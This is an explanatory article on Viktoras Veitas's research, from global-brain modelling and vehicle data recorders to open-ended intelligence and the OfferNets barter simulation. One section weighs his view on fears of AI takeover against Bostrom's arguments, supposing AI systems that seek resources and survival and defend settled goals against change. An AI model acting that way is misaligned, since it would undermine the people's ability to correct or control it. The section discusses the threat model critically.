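# Viktoras (Kabir) Veitas: from the Global Brain Institute to SingularityNET and NuNet

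## Career and intellectual setting

Viktoras Kabir Veitas is a researcher and entrepreneur who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and distributed computing. He earned a doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and worked as an AI researcher at SingularityNET, a project to build a decentralized network of AI services. He then co-founded NuNet, a network for sharing computing power, which he now leads. Much of his research concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. He studies how such intelligence could arise from many independent parts that no one directs.

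Veitas's career is of interest mainly for his long attempt to turn a philosophical theory of intelligence into working infrastructure. He developed the theory, open-ended intelligence, with the philosopher and engineer David Weinbaum. It holds that agents and their goals form over time. He then wrote software to test related ideas in a simulated market, and later helped found a network meant to run real computing jobs on other people's machines. He has said little in public about AI risk.

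Veitas has used several forms of his name, but the work under all of them belongs to one person. He signed his doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (Veitas, 2019), as Viktoras Kabir Veitas. His supervisor, Francis Heylighen, called him "Kabir (Viktoras) Veitas" when announcing the public defence in *PhD defense Kabir Veitas "Synthetic Cognitive Development"*, a notice from the Centre Leo Apostel (CLEA), the VUB research centre where Veitas did his doctoral work. He appears as Viktoras Veitas on an earlier paper, *Cognitive Development of the Web* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2015), with the same e-mail address that he later used under the full name. The Dr. Kabir Veitas of NuNet has a 2019 doctorate in interdisciplinary studies, which matches the thesis.

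### From business to research

Veitas worked in business before he went into research. According to NuNet's biography of him, his first degree was in business administration, and he later earned two master's degrees. In *Interview with Nunet, a global economy of decentralized computing*, published by The Cryptonomist in February 2022, he described himself as a former strategic business consultant, executive and manager. The NuNet biography also lists experience in project management, cost-benefit analysis and negotiations among many stakeholders. Neither account names an employer or dates this work.

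The Belgian research portal (researchportal.be, *Viktoras Veitas*) lists him as a member of CLEA from 15 February 2012. It is less clear about when he left, because it lists two overlapping CLEA memberships, one that ended in October 2022 and another that is still open.

| Date | Step | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Degree in business administration | His biography at NuNet only |
| 2007 | Master's in international business management | His biography at NuNet only |
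| 2009 | Master's in AI | His biography at NuNet only |
| 15 February 2012 | Start of CLEA membership | researchportal.be |
| 24 September 2015 | First entry under doctoral supervision | researchportal.be |
| 1 January 2017 | Start of membership in SMIT, a VUB group that studies media and technology | researchportal.be |
| 21 March 2019 | Date on the thesis | Veitas |
| 18 June 2019 | Public defence | CLEA for the day, researchportal.be for the year |
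| 2019 to late 2021 | NuNet's incubation at SingularityNET | His own account to The Cryptonomist |

Veitas does not say in either of his own accounts when he started working at SingularityNET. He told The Cryptonomist that he became involved with blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, between 2013 and 2015, while he was an academic working on AGI and collective intelligence. The research he started with his future co-founders led him to SingularityNET, and NuNet grew out of that.

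### The Brussels groups and the global brain

At the VUB, Veitas joined a small cluster of research groups with overlapping members: the centre CLEA, the associated Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group (ECCO), and the Global Brain Institute, the youngest of the three. According to CLEA's *global brain and the future information society*, a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation enabled the centre to create the institute within its own framework. web3.lu (2013) dates the founding to January 2012, a month before Veitas's CLEA membership began.

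Heylighen, a VUB professor who studies how complex systems organize themselves, connects the groups. According to his home page of June 2018, *Francis Heylighen*, he directed ECCO and the Global Brain Institute and was soon to direct CLEA as well. The groups shared a seminar series, and people moved easily between affiliations. Veitas spoke in ECCO's series as a member of the Global Brain Institute and did his doctoral research in CLEA, so a different affiliation on one of his papers doesn't necessarily mean he had changed jobs.

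The institute grew out of the Global Brain Group, a discussion forum that Heylighen and Ben Goertzel founded in 1996, according to web3.lu. Goertzel is an AGI researcher, the chief executive of SingularityNET, and the main architect of OpenCog, a software system and design for human-level general intelligence. He had known Heylighen for about sixteen years when Veitas arrived in Brussels.

In *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, a seminar abstract of May 2013, Heylighen described the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all the people on the planet, connected through the Internet and related technologies. He attributes this intelligence to the network as a whole, which makes decisions and solves problems through the interactions of its parts, much as a brain does through its neurons. In a historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen,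 2011), he wrote that "no individual, organization or machine is in control of this system". In his CLEA biography, *Francis Heylighen*, he holds that humanity is going through a "metasystem transition", in which separate systems become parts of a larger one with its own level of organization.

People connected by the Internet solve some problems that none of them could solve alone. It is much harder to establish whether the whole network is becoming more intelligent, and the answer depends on what one measures. CLEA itself calls the idea a "guiding metaphor". The institute's researchers tried to go beyond metaphor by writing a mathematical model of the global brain that they could simulate on a computer. Veitas's first work at the institute was on this model.

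### Challenge propagation

Heylighen, Evo Busseniers, Veitas, Clément Vidal and Weinbaum wrote the working paper that set out the model. Heylighen described how the model's central mechanism, "challenge propagation", works.

The model represents people as agents in a network. The links between them have a direction and a weight, which stands for the strength of the social connection. Each agent has a need vector *n*, a list of numbers describing the situation it wants. A situation vector *s* describes some phenomenon as the agent experiences it now. The challenge is the difference between the two:

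*c* = *s* − *n*

A challenge is a problem or an opportunity that an agent can benefit from dealing with. Each agent has limited abilities and its own needs, so it usually extracts only part of the benefit. It then passes the challenge along its links to other agents, which can extract some of the rest. Suppose a household doesn't know how to mend its leaking roof. A neighbour lends a tarpaulin, which deals with part of the problem, and tells a roofer, who can deal with the rest and earn a fee. Useful links grow stronger over time, while counterproductive ones weaken and eventually disappear. If the mechanism works as Heylighen hoped, challenges increasingly reach the agents best able to handle them, and groups of agents benefit more together than they could separately.

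Busseniers built a first simulation in Matlab, a programming environment for numerical work. In *Simulating the Global Brain with MATLAB* (2013), Busseniers varied settings such as the rate at which links learn and the share of challenges that agents pass on. The main criterion was how much the network's distributed intelligence increased. Busseniers also examined the shape of the evolved networks to find out which kinds of agent became connected to each other.

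In November 2013, *ChallProp* (Veitas, 2013) presented a more general tool, an open-source framework for running such simulations and analysing their results. A researcher specifies how individual agents behave and interact, runs the model, and looks for patterns in the flow of information through the whole network. Veitas proposed interpreting these patterns as the system's collective intelligence. He made the software modular so that users could change the model's parameters and represent many real situations, and he expected it to become a general framework for simulating how collective intelligence emerges.

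A simulation of this kind can show whether a given learning rule makes a network better at routing challenges, but not whether the real Internet follows that rule. People may strengthen a connection because it entertains or flatters them, and a network that learns from such signals will not necessarily get better at solving problems. Heylighen described the network's growing efficiency as an assumption.

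The model also gives each agent its needs at the outset. In later work, Veitas and Weinbaum instead ask how agents come to have goals at all. The two had already begun writing together in broader terms, treating people and their technologies, institutions, culture and natural environment as a single "super-organism", shaped both by the agents in it and by what emerges from their interactions at many scales.

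Weinbaum, who often goes by the name Weaver, came to philosophy from engineering. CLEA's profile *Weaver D.R. Weinbaum* lists a master's degree in electronics and computer engineering from Tel Aviv University in 1989, a VUB doctorate in 2018, and interests ranging from cybernetics to Butoh dance. He was by far Veitas's closest collaborator, and co-authored six of the seven publications that researchportal.be lists for Veitas from 2014 to 2019, all except the thesis.

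### Recorders for self-driving cars

While working on his thesis, Veitas also took up technology policy. He joined SMIT in 2017, and in February 2018 he and his SMIT colleague Simon Delaere completed two linked papers on autonomous vehicles. The papers are his most practical academic work and contain his clearest proposal for how a society might keep track of what AI systems do.

The first paper is about method. Veitas and Delaere (2018), in *Policy Scan and Technology Strategy Design methodology*, began from a circular difficulty. Engineers need to know what the law will require before they design a product, and legislators need to know what the product will do before they write the law. Veitas and Delaere concluded that neither side can settle its half first. Their procedure has three stages:

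- The researcher analyses policy documents and interviews the people involved.
- The researcher uses the findings to choose or correct the direction of the inquiry.
- The researcher models a possible solution.

The stages overlap, and the researcher repeats them until the parties can agree on a specific problem and a specific technology that would ease it. Much of the theory behind this process comes from sociology. For example, Veitas and Delaere follow actor-network theory in treating laws, standards and devices as participants in the network alongside people.

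The approach fits a consultant's experience of conflicting interests and also shows a trace of Veitas's philosophical work with Weinbaum. The central concept of that work is individuation, the process by which a distinct individual comes to be, and Veitas and Delaere wrote that the assumptions guiding a theory "individuate" when someone applies it. The method is hard to assess because they developed it on a single case of their own choosing and advised users to revisit it for every new situation, so it is unclear what would count as a failure.

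The case led Veitas and Delaere (2018) to propose an event data recorder for automated driving, described in *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles*. This tamper-proof device would let investigators reconstruct exactly what happened before and after an accident. It would collect data from the sensors, the components that make driving decisions (including neural networks), and the brakes and throttle. It would also keep messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment, since those can change what a car does.

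The proposed system must securely identify which component sent each message and attach a timestamp and an access category. It must also carry messages between components without altering them, store those that the rules require, and answer queries from authorized parties without exposing other people's private data. Veitas and Delaere judged that existing vehicles fell seriously short of these requirements. A modern car had more than 50 connected control units, and they found no practical protection against tampering in the internal networks of cars then on the road. They pointed to two security designs from academic research, Sancus and VulCAN, that could provide this protection.

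Access to vehicle data was contentious. Carmakers and their suppliers wanted the data to go to the manufacturer's own server, which would control access to it. Veitas and Delaere judged this the most likely outcome because they did not expect the European Union to intervene in the market. They also thought it incomplete, since cars would still exchange data directly with one another and with repair equipment, and the manufacturer's server would not authenticate those messages. Regulators were still working out what a recorder would have to store, but Veitas and Delaere advised against waiting. They urged carmakers, suppliers and security researchers to build a prototype together and make it easy to reconfigure as the rules changed.

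Veitas and Delaere described the vehicle recorder as a step towards "black boxes" for autonomous robots and AI in general, in line with a transparency principle that the European Parliament had proposed in 2017. Such a log would help to establish what a system received, decided and did, which courts and insurers need to know. It would do less to explain a decision, because a record of the messages that enter and leave a neural network does not show why the network selected one action over another. A recorder also does not prevent accidents by itself.

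### The thesis, its funders and its examiners

Veitas presented the thesis as a "design inquiry", a study that aims to create an intelligent system and not only a theory of one. One of its opening mottoes is William Blake's line "I must create a system, or be enslaved by another person's". Veitas compared the work to a thread hanging in salt water, on which crystals grow in unpredictable forms, and acknowledged that such a process has no clear criterion of success. Near the end he discussed possible applications, starting with smart mobility, the field of his papers with Delaere. Another was cloud computing and related, more dispersed forms of computing, the field that NuNet would enter.

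In his acknowledgements, Veitas thanked two funders, the SingularityNET Foundation and the Yuri Milner Foundation, whose donation had also made the Global Brain Institute possible. He named six examiners: Ann Nowé and Pieter Ballon, both professors at the VUB; Harry Halpin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Marta Lenartowicz, who had written with Heylighen on the global brain; Weinbaum, who was also on his advisory committee; and Goertzel, whom the thesis lists at Xiamen University of Technology.

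Goertzel had three connections with Veitas's work. He examined the thesis, headed SingularityNET, whose foundation had helped to fund the thesis, and co-founded NuNet. Veitas disclosed the funders and the examiners on the same page, and there is no evidence that the overlap influenced the examination. The overlap does show how small this research community was. NuNet's three co-founders are Veitas and two of his examiners, Goertzel and Weinbaum.

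## Open-ended intelligence: the theory developed with David Weinbaum

Heylighen's model of the global brain specified every agent's needs in advance. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, asked how agents acquire goals and how agents come to exist. They presented a shorter version at the AGI conference in 2016 and published the full paper in a journal in 2017.

### Intelligence as achieving goals

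They challenged a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many kinds of environment. An agent observes its environment, acts on it, and receives a reward that depends on how well the result suits its goal. A more intelligent agent receives more reward across more environments. Hutter also designed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such an agent, which starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment and learns from what it observes.

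Weinbaum and Veitas objected that even AIXI assumes an agent, a boundary between the agent and its environment, and a goal that makes some situations better than others. Organisms and institutions have to acquire all of these.

Suppose several parents on one street start looking after each other's children when the local nursery closes. Each only wants to get to work. Five years later they have a cooperative with a rented hall, two employees, an admissions policy, and a plan to buy a building and train childcare workers. None of them started out with this plan. Legg and Hutter's definition can help assess how well the cooperative now pursues the plan, but it is much harder to apply to the first few weeks, when nobody could have said who belonged to the group or what would count as success.

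AIXI starts with completely general assumptions about its environment, but Weinbaum and Veitas argued that it would be absurd to fill the gap with an equally general goal, because any action that serves some goals will set back others. The cooperative, for example, cannot both expand and stay small. Having a goal means having a particular perspective, and they thought that forming this perspective already takes a kind of intelligence. As they put it, "general intelligence never starts with solving a problem but much earlier", when someone or something identifies the problem.

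This argument is persuasive about the origins of intelligence but less damaging to the definition as a measure, since a measure of intelligence doesn't have to explain how intelligence develops. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves described their account as complementary. One of their criticisms is also overstated. They wrote that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, because nobody can determine in advance how those agents will respond. But in Hutter's framework an environment's response can depend on everything the agent has done so far, so the environment can include a rival that learns. It is harder to explain how an agent could predict others as complex as itself.

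### How a new individual forms

Weinbaum and Veitas traced the difficulty to a habit, which they associated with Aristotle, of thinking that the world consists of finished individuals with stable properties. Anyone who thinks this way explains a new individual by pointing to earlier ones. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon instead started with individuation and treated the individual as a temporary phase of that process.

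They turned to another French philosopher, Gilles Deleuze, for help explaining how anything can make sense of the world before there is someone to do it. David Hume derived knowledge from experience, which leaves open who has the experience. Immanuel Kant assumed a subject who already had notions such as space and time, without explaining where those notions came from. Deleuze assumed neither subjects nor objects at the start and asked how both could emerge together.

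For Weinbaum and Veitas, individuation begins with an incompatibility. The parents need a joint arrangement, but they work different hours and disagree about sweets and television. These differences create pressures, or "intensities", that drive change. The pressures disappear if the parents settle every difference, but the group breaks up if the pressures grow too strong.

As long as neither happens, the group is *metastable*, meaning it holds together for now but could still change. A standard example from physics is water that stays liquid below its freezing point until a knock turns it to ice. In that case, the possible end states exist from the start. Simondon's idea of metastability is broader, because the range of possible states can itself change. Once the parents hire a hall, they can admit children from other streets, which they could not do when they met in kitchens.

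Simondon called the mechanism of individuation *transduction*. It is a chain in which structures (*S*) and operations (*O*) keep changing each other:

*S*₁ → *O*₁ → *S*₂ → *O*₂ → *S*₃ → …

The parents' first rota is a structure that determines who works together. Their experience of working together leads them to write a second rota with a rule about sick children, and that rule then changes how they work. Each step limits what can come next without fully determining it. Simondon's own example was a growing crystal, in which each layer is a template for the next.

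The members of the group also constrain one another. They strengthen the links that work well and let others lapse, much as agents do in the global brain model. They adjust their behaviour too, so a parent who is always late may become punctual when the others stop covering. Weinbaum and Veitas held that this requires feedback, because no lasting pattern can emerge between two agents if one affects the other but is not affected in return.

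Eventually some of these interactions may form a loop. Fees pay the staff, the staff keep the hall open, and the open hall brings in fees. Each process in the loop depends on others and helps to sustain others. Weinbaum and Veitas called this an *operational closure*, a term from the enactive approach to cognitive science, which studies cognition as an interaction between an agent and its environment. The cooperative is now an individual, although its members remain separate people who can leave or join other groups. It could replace every founding family, one at a time, and carry on. Weinbaum and Veitas called this a *fluid identity* and thought most individuals have one.

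The cooperative can also become part of a larger body, such as a citywide federation. Parts and wholes then influence each other. The parents' working hours limit what the cooperative can do, while a federation that favours trained staff changes whom the cooperative hires.

Values form in the same way. Enactive theorists hold that a living system's basic value is the preservation of its own identity. Weinbaum and Veitas thought instead that values and identities take shape together. Their example was a market price, which emerges from many separate negotiations. The cooperative's members might argue for years about whether low fees matter more than qualified staff before one of these priorities becomes policy. Once a value settles, it helps define the individual and tends to resist change.

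Open-ended intelligence is the process by which many different agents become better coordinated and give rise to new individuals. Weinbaum and Veitas considered natural evolution its most significant example, but they also attributed at least a limited intelligence to rivers, galaxies and wars. A concept this broad needs some way to distinguish more intelligent processes from less intelligent ones.

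### Measurement and prediction

In their appendices, Weinbaum and Veitas sketched a measure that uses entropy, *H*, which expresses uncertainty about a system's state. The *integration* of a population *P* is the sum of its agents' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

*I*(*P*) = Σ *H*(*p*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*)

Suppose two parents each attend half of the cooperative's meetings. If they decide independently, each parent's attendance has an entropy of 1 bit and their joint attendance has an entropy of 2 bits, so their integration is zero. If they always come together, their joint attendance has an entropy of 1 bit, so their integration is 1 bit. To find the boundary of a group, Weinbaum and Veitas divided its integration by the information it shares with everyone outside it. A ratio well above 1 indicates a distinct cluster.

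Integration isn't enough by itself, because agents that all do exactly the same thing would score highly. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore added *operational complexity* (*OC*), which is meant to capture how many different behaviours the system can produce. They expressed intelligence at time *t* as a function of both:

*Int*ₜ(*P*) = *F*(*I*ₜ(*P*), *OC*ₜ(*P*))

They did not specify the function *F*, so the formula yields no score. Their account of operational complexity is also inconsistent. They stated in the main text that completely independent agents have the highest operational complexity, but the formula in the appendix calculates it from the information that different parts of the population share. Independent agents share none, so their score is zero.

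Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledged that measurement was an open problem, and they were unsure whether anyone could quantify individuation in general. Their formulas can show that agents affect one another, but not what a signal means to the agents who receive it, which matters a great deal when the agents are people.

They also denied that anyone could predict the outcome of an individuation, either by deduction or by generalizing from earlier cases, because the outcome is undetermined until the agents interact. This is reasonable about details, since nobody at the first kitchen meeting could have foreseen the plan to buy a building. But a theory can yield predictions without specifying every detail. Evolutionary biologists cannot say which species will appear next, yet they make testable claims about populations. The claim about feedback could be tested by checking whether groups with two-way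 influence form lasting clusters more often than groups with one-way influence. Until someone obtains results like these, the theory describes how individuals form better than it explains why some groups become individuals and others fall apart. Weinbaum and Veitas called for a simulation, partly to find out whether truly open-ended systems are possible in practice.

### Synthetic cognitive development

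A few months before the paper on open-ended intelligence, Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) approached the same process through psychology in *Synthetic Cognitive Development*. Jean Piaget had described stages through which children's thinking develops. Robert Kegan extended this idea to the whole of life and argued that at each new stage people can examine something that was previously part of themselves. Weinbaum and Veitas generalized the pattern to any cognitive system, including societies and machines.

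In their model, a system develops by alternating between integration, in which its parts become more coordinated, and disintegration, in which they become less so. The model draws on *cognitive dissonance*, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs. When dissonance is low, the system follows a fairly predictable path. When it is high, several paths open up, and the system may reach a more complex form of organization. A quarrel about admitting outsiders, for example, might lead the cooperative to split, return to informal babysitting or reorganize as a business. Weinbaum and Veitas suggested that emotions help determine which path a person takes by changing how sensitive that person is to events. They also argued that development has no necessary final stage. Children pass through similar stages partly because their genes and the people around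 them exert similar pressures.

The argument is weakest where it extends cognitive dissonance from people to systems in general. In *Living Cognitive Society*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2016) reason that dissonance is a form of uncertainty, that entropy measures uncertainty, and that entropy also corresponds to disorder in a complex system. But dissonance can occur without uncertainty, since a smoker who is certain that smoking kills may feel a great deal of dissonance. Experiments support Festinger's theory for people, but they do not show that societies or machines develop in the same way.

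Veitas brought this work together in the third chapter of his thesis, which describes three ways for agents to become compatible. They can act at the same time (synchronization), exchange signals that fit together in meaning (coherence), or jointly perform a function (coordination). Agents reinforce the connections that make them more compatible and suppress others, until some groups become distinct individuals. He and Weinbaum had adapted this mechanism from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory of how groups of neurons select one another.

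Veitas's contribution can only partly be separated from Weinbaum's. Weinbaum is the first author of the two theoretical papers, but the one on synthetic cognitive development has a note that both authors contributed equally. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014), an essay on the future of society, has the same note and lists Veitas first. In his thesis, Veitas thanked Weinbaum for introducing him to the philosophy of individuation and credited him with developing the full metaphysical framework.

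In the thesis, Veitas moved the theory towards engineering. He arranged concepts of intelligence along an axis from freedom to constraint. A deterministic algorithm is at the constrained end, because its rules fix its behaviour before it runs. Open-ended intelligence is at the free end, where goals and forms of behaviour are still undecided. Veitas thought the most interesting kinds of intelligence lie in between, and he wanted to design a system that could develop its own constraints as it ran. He proposed to represent the system's structure as a network of data that many separate processes could read and change.

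### A society of worldviews

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum applied similar ideas to a future society of humans, AI agents and combinations of the two. They described this society as an ecology of worldviews, meaning ways of making sense of the world and acting in it. The worldviews would be diverse and open to exchange, and people could adopt or discard parts of them.

They saw the fragility of a highly connected world, where local shocks can spread quickly, as an existential risk. They also thought technology already allowed a person of modest means to build a nuclear device or a lethal biological agent. They imagined three possible futures: collapse, a forceful attempt to control progress, or abundance. To reach abundance, they recommended imitating evolution by running many small experiments, abandoning the failures and spreading the successes. They hoped this would make society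 "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that benefit from disorder.

Veitas and Weinbaum expected temporary coalitions to take over the work of nation states under what they called *distributed social governance*. They took open-source software as their model. An informal group of eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it ran on about half of the world's web servers.

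The comparison with evolution holds only if each failure harms few people. That is true of a failed software project, but an engineered pathogen could spread worldwide. Veitas and Weinbaum proposed a common platform to protect the system's basic operation, but to stop someone from releasing a pathogen, it would need some of the enforcement power they hoped to dissolve.

In *Living Cognitive Society*, Veitas and Weinbaum applied the framework to the present. They described society as "viscous", with hierarchies that provide only temporary, local stability. They therefore argued that governments make society less resilient by trying to preserve existing institutions during rapid change. They counted corporations and Wikipedia as agents with their own worldviews, along with decentralized autonomous organizations, which run largely on software and might need no human managers. They left the question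 of how to govern such a society mainly to future research.

### The fear of an AI takeover

In the first chapter of his thesis, Veitas wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and exterminating humans resonates, mostly in Western societies, partly because people keep reducing intelligence to efficient optimization, which AI is likely to do better than humans. He cited a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for this view of intelligence. He noted that the same societies often treat people as machines and judge them by how well they perform as employees, soldiers or spouses. Veitas himself believed intelligence is "an open-ended creative exploration for opportunities and growth".

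This explains why people might find the fear compelling, but does not show that it is mistaken. In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. He argued that almost any level of this skill could be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival.

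Bostrom's argument requires only a capable system that pursues goals. Anyone who prefers a richer definition of intelligence can call the skill Bostrom describes "competence" instead, and the argument still holds. If the childcare cooperative became very effective at acquiring every building on the street, its neighbours would have a problem whether or not they considered it intelligent.

The same applies to Veitas's objection that diagrams ranking all minds on a single scale treat the environment as fixed, when agents actually change it. He may be right that no single scale can rank every kind of mind, but a machine could still be better than people at the particular things that would let it gain power over them.

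Veitas could best reply that a system's goals may change as it develops. Bostrom argued that an agent with a final goal usually has reason to protect that goal from change, since its future self will be less likely to achieve the goal if it no longer wants to. But a system that is still forming may have no final goal to protect, and the people around it could influence what it comes to value. The parents shaped the cooperative this way because they could object to its plans or leave.

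Changing goals could also be a reason for alarm, since a system might acquire new ones after developers had tested it and found its original goals acceptable. Weinbaum and Veitas wrote that open-ended intelligence seems inherently unpredictable in what it finally produces, and therefore difficult to direct towards a useful purpose. In their theory, mutual adjustment requires influence in both directions, but people may have little influence over a system much more capable than they are. They also held that settled values resist change, so a mature system might defend its goals much as Bostrom feared. The reply is therefore less reassuring about a system that is already powerful and has settled goals than about one that is still developing and depends on people.

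## OfferNets: testing decentralized exchange in simulation

Veitas and Weinbaum had called for a simulation, and Veitas took this up in his thesis. He designed a way of computing without a central controller and tested it in OfferNets, a simulated market in which agents look for goods to exchange. The main result was that a central program almost always finished the search sooner than his decentralized method.

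### A computing model with no centre

The software follows the theory's chain of structures and operations. It represents structures as shared data and operations as processes, or pieces of running code. Veitas let each process read and change only the data near it.

He coordinated them through *stigmergy*, in which agents respond to traces that others leave in a shared environment. An ant that finds food leaves a scented trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, and the colony ends up with a good route that no ant planned. Computer models of ants usually treat the ground as a single map that the programmer draws in advance. Veitas replaced the map with a network of the processes themselves.

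He based the processes on the *actor model*, which Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger proposed in 1973. An actor is an independent process with an address and a private memory. It can send a message to any actor whose address it has, create a new actor, or change how it will handle its next message. The model guarantees that every message arrives but does not limit how long this takes, so actors have no common clock and may receive messages in different orders.

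Messages alone leave no lasting trace, so Veitas added a *graph*, a network of points and links. A *graph traversal* is a search that starts at one point and follows links according to a rule. In his example, the graph is a road map, and the rule is to take any dirt road to an outpost and then any bridge to a town. Three dirt roads leave the starting point, so the search splits into three. Two branches end at outposts with no bridges. The third reaches an outpost with bridges to three towns, which are the result.

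In the combined design, every actor is also a point in the graph and stores only its own links. A search is a message that contains the rule. Each actor that receives the message checks its links, carries out the next step and forwards the message along the links that qualify. Some messages create new links, which change the routes open to later messages, much as the ants' trail guides later ants.

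An actor could still try to learn the state of the whole network, but Veitas pointed out that this would take a lot of memory or communication. The actor could store a copy of everything, which would take about as much memory as all the other actors have together, or it could ask every actor whenever it needed information. In a network of a million actors, asking everyone once would take a million requests and a million replies, and some actors would probably change before the last reply arrived. Storing a copy makes more sense when memory is plentiful and the network changes slowly, while asking makes more sense when messages are fast and use few resources and the network changes often.

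A system can be centralized in one respect and decentralized in another. Veitas gives the example of Bitcoin, which has a single shared ledger, but many separate people and organizations control the computers that maintain it. The same distinction applies to his own simulation.

### Trading without a common currency

Goertzel proposed the *offer network* as a possible basis for an economy without money. Simple barter requires two people who each have what the other wants. An offer network also matches offers and demands in longer chains, so people can trade even when no two of them could barter directly.

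The idea was under discussion by April 2014. In *Fwd*, Monson (2014) forwarded an e-mail in which Shann Turnbull, a correspondent on the Brussels groups' mailing lists, told Goertzel that the idea resembled the Local Exchange Trading Schemes already running in hundreds of places. Members of these schemes usually pay in a local credit, so they still have a common unit of value. Heylighen then connected offer networks to the global brain in *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*. He treated demands as problems and offers as opportunities, so matching them was a form of the collective problem-solving he had already tried to model.

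Veitas was interested in the information that prices omit. He observed that people often come to a flea market with only a vague idea of what they want, and form their preferences while they look around and haggle. Standard economic models, however, assume that buyers already have complete and consistent preferences. Because people in a large digital market can't talk face to face, he wanted the market to match them on many aspects of what they value.

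SingularityNET had a more practical interest, because AI programs on its network would pay one another in crypto tokens. SingularityNET's *Implementation* sets out a plan to make offer networks an alternative to these payments. A promise to pay tokens would become one kind of offer among others, and a program could instead describe images in return for data or computing time. The plan also included research into which exchanges between AI programs would work better this way, but the later experiment did not address that question.

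SingularityNET's *Offer Network* (2018) traces OfferNets to research and discussions that culminated in a 2015 workshop at the VUB. Veitas developed OfferNets as a SingularityNET project, and SingularityNET published the code and data under its own name. He reported the results in his 2019 thesis.

### How OfferNets finds an exchange

Each agent in OfferNets represents a market participant. An agent has one or more "works", each of which pairs an item the agent offers with one it demands. Agents also have links to other agents they know. A newcomer can join only through an existing member, so a path of acquaintances connects every pair of agents.

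In the simulations, a number between 0 and 1 describes each item. Veitas calculated the similarity of two items from the difference between their numbers:

similarity = 1 − |value₁ − value₂|

Suppose A offers an item with the value 0.20 and wants one with the value 0.81. B offers 0.80 and wants 0.52, while C offers 0.50 and wants 0.22. No two of them can swap, but each offer is close to what another agent wants.

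| Possible transfer | Similarity | Link at a threshold of 0.95 | Link at a threshold of 0.985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's item (0.20) to C, who wants 0.22 | 0.98 | Yes | No |
| C's item (0.50) to B, who wants 0.52 | 0.98 | Yes | No |
| B's item (0.80) to A, who wants 0.81 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.95, the three links form a closed loop, or *cycle*, and everyone can trade. At 0.985, only the link from B to A remains. B would give something away and get nothing back, so no exchange takes place. Agents can also set their own thresholds for what they will accept. If A insists on 0.985 but B and C will accept 0.98, the exchange is possible again, because A receives the closest match.

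The software can create similarity links in two ways. In the centralized version, one program collects all the items and compares each with every other. For *n* items, this takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In the decentralized version, each agent searches through its acquaintances, up to a set number of steps, and compares its own items with those it finds. In both versions, a second search then starts from one agent's work and follows the links between offers and demands until it returns to its starting point.

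The threshold strongly affects the number of links. If the items' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two items chosen at random have a 1 − *t*² chance of a link at threshold *t*, which is 19% at 0.9 and about 10% at 0.95. Even a small market can therefore produce a dense network. Veitas illustrated one in which 75 agents had 306 items between them, and the search created 46,574 similarity links.

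### The experiment

To compare the two methods, Veitas hid a possible exchange in a network and measured how long each method took to find it. The program first connected the agents, either at random or as a *small world*, in which a short path links any two agents. It then gave a chain of matching items to randomly chosen agents and added one agent whose offer and demand would close the chain into a cycle. Unrelated offers and demands made the search more realistic. Veitas varied the number of agents, the length of the chain, the number of unrelated offers and demands, the similarity thresholds and how far a decentralized search could travel.

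He analysed 1,554 simulations, which took 757 hours in total and produced about a billion recorded events. SingularityNET's *Tidy experiment with well distributed properties* (2018) gives the settings for one series: 50 to 800 agents, chain lengths of 5, 10 and 20, and maximum search distances of 5, 10 and 30 steps. Exchanges required exact matches, so the series did not test whether agents could use near matches like those in the example above. The program crashed at about 400 agents, and SingularityNET had to rerun part of the series.

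Veitas found that centralized search was almost always faster than decentralized search. Centralized search slowed down as the number of agents, works and items grew, but the number of links between them made little difference. Decentralized search slowed down as either number grew, since every extra link is another path to follow. The agents searched independently, and once one had found a cycle, there was no easy way to stop the others, so they sometimes found the same cycle several times.

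SingularityNET's *Experiment #1*, an account of the same simulations, reports better results for decentralized search, putting it slightly ahead in networks with few links and behind only in those with more than about a million. But a note on the timing chart describes centralized search as somewhat faster and calls for further investigation, so the crossover point is uncertain.

SingularityNET timed decentralized search by adding up the time that all the agents spent on it. If 100 agents each search for one second at the same moment, this method records 100 seconds, though the answer may be ready after one. The figures are therefore a better guide to total computing than to a user's wait, which could be much shorter with enough machines.

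Decentralized search also sometimes missed the cycle altogether. In random networks, it often failed when limited to 5 or 10 steps. With a limit of 30 steps, it usually succeeded. In the small-world networks, no two agents were more than about 10 steps apart. A search that could cover that distance always found the cycle, but one limited to 5 steps sometimes missed it.

The perfect score in small-world networks confirms that the program worked, but it is not surprising. A search that can travel between the two most distant agents can reach everyone, so each agent searches the entire network. Local search is attractive in a large market because an agent might find a good trade after searching only a small part of it. The experiment provides little evidence of this, since the shallow searches failed.

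### What the simulation left out

OfferNets stopped once it had found a possible exchange. Veitas also described how agents might complete one, which would involve choosing between overlapping cycles, agreeing to imperfect matches and establishing trust. SingularityNET's *Decentralized computing in OfferNet(s)* leaves this for later experiments. Completing an exchange is arguably the hardest part of barter. Three strangers whose offers match perfectly still have to decide who hands over their goods first, and the exchange fails if one of them backs out.

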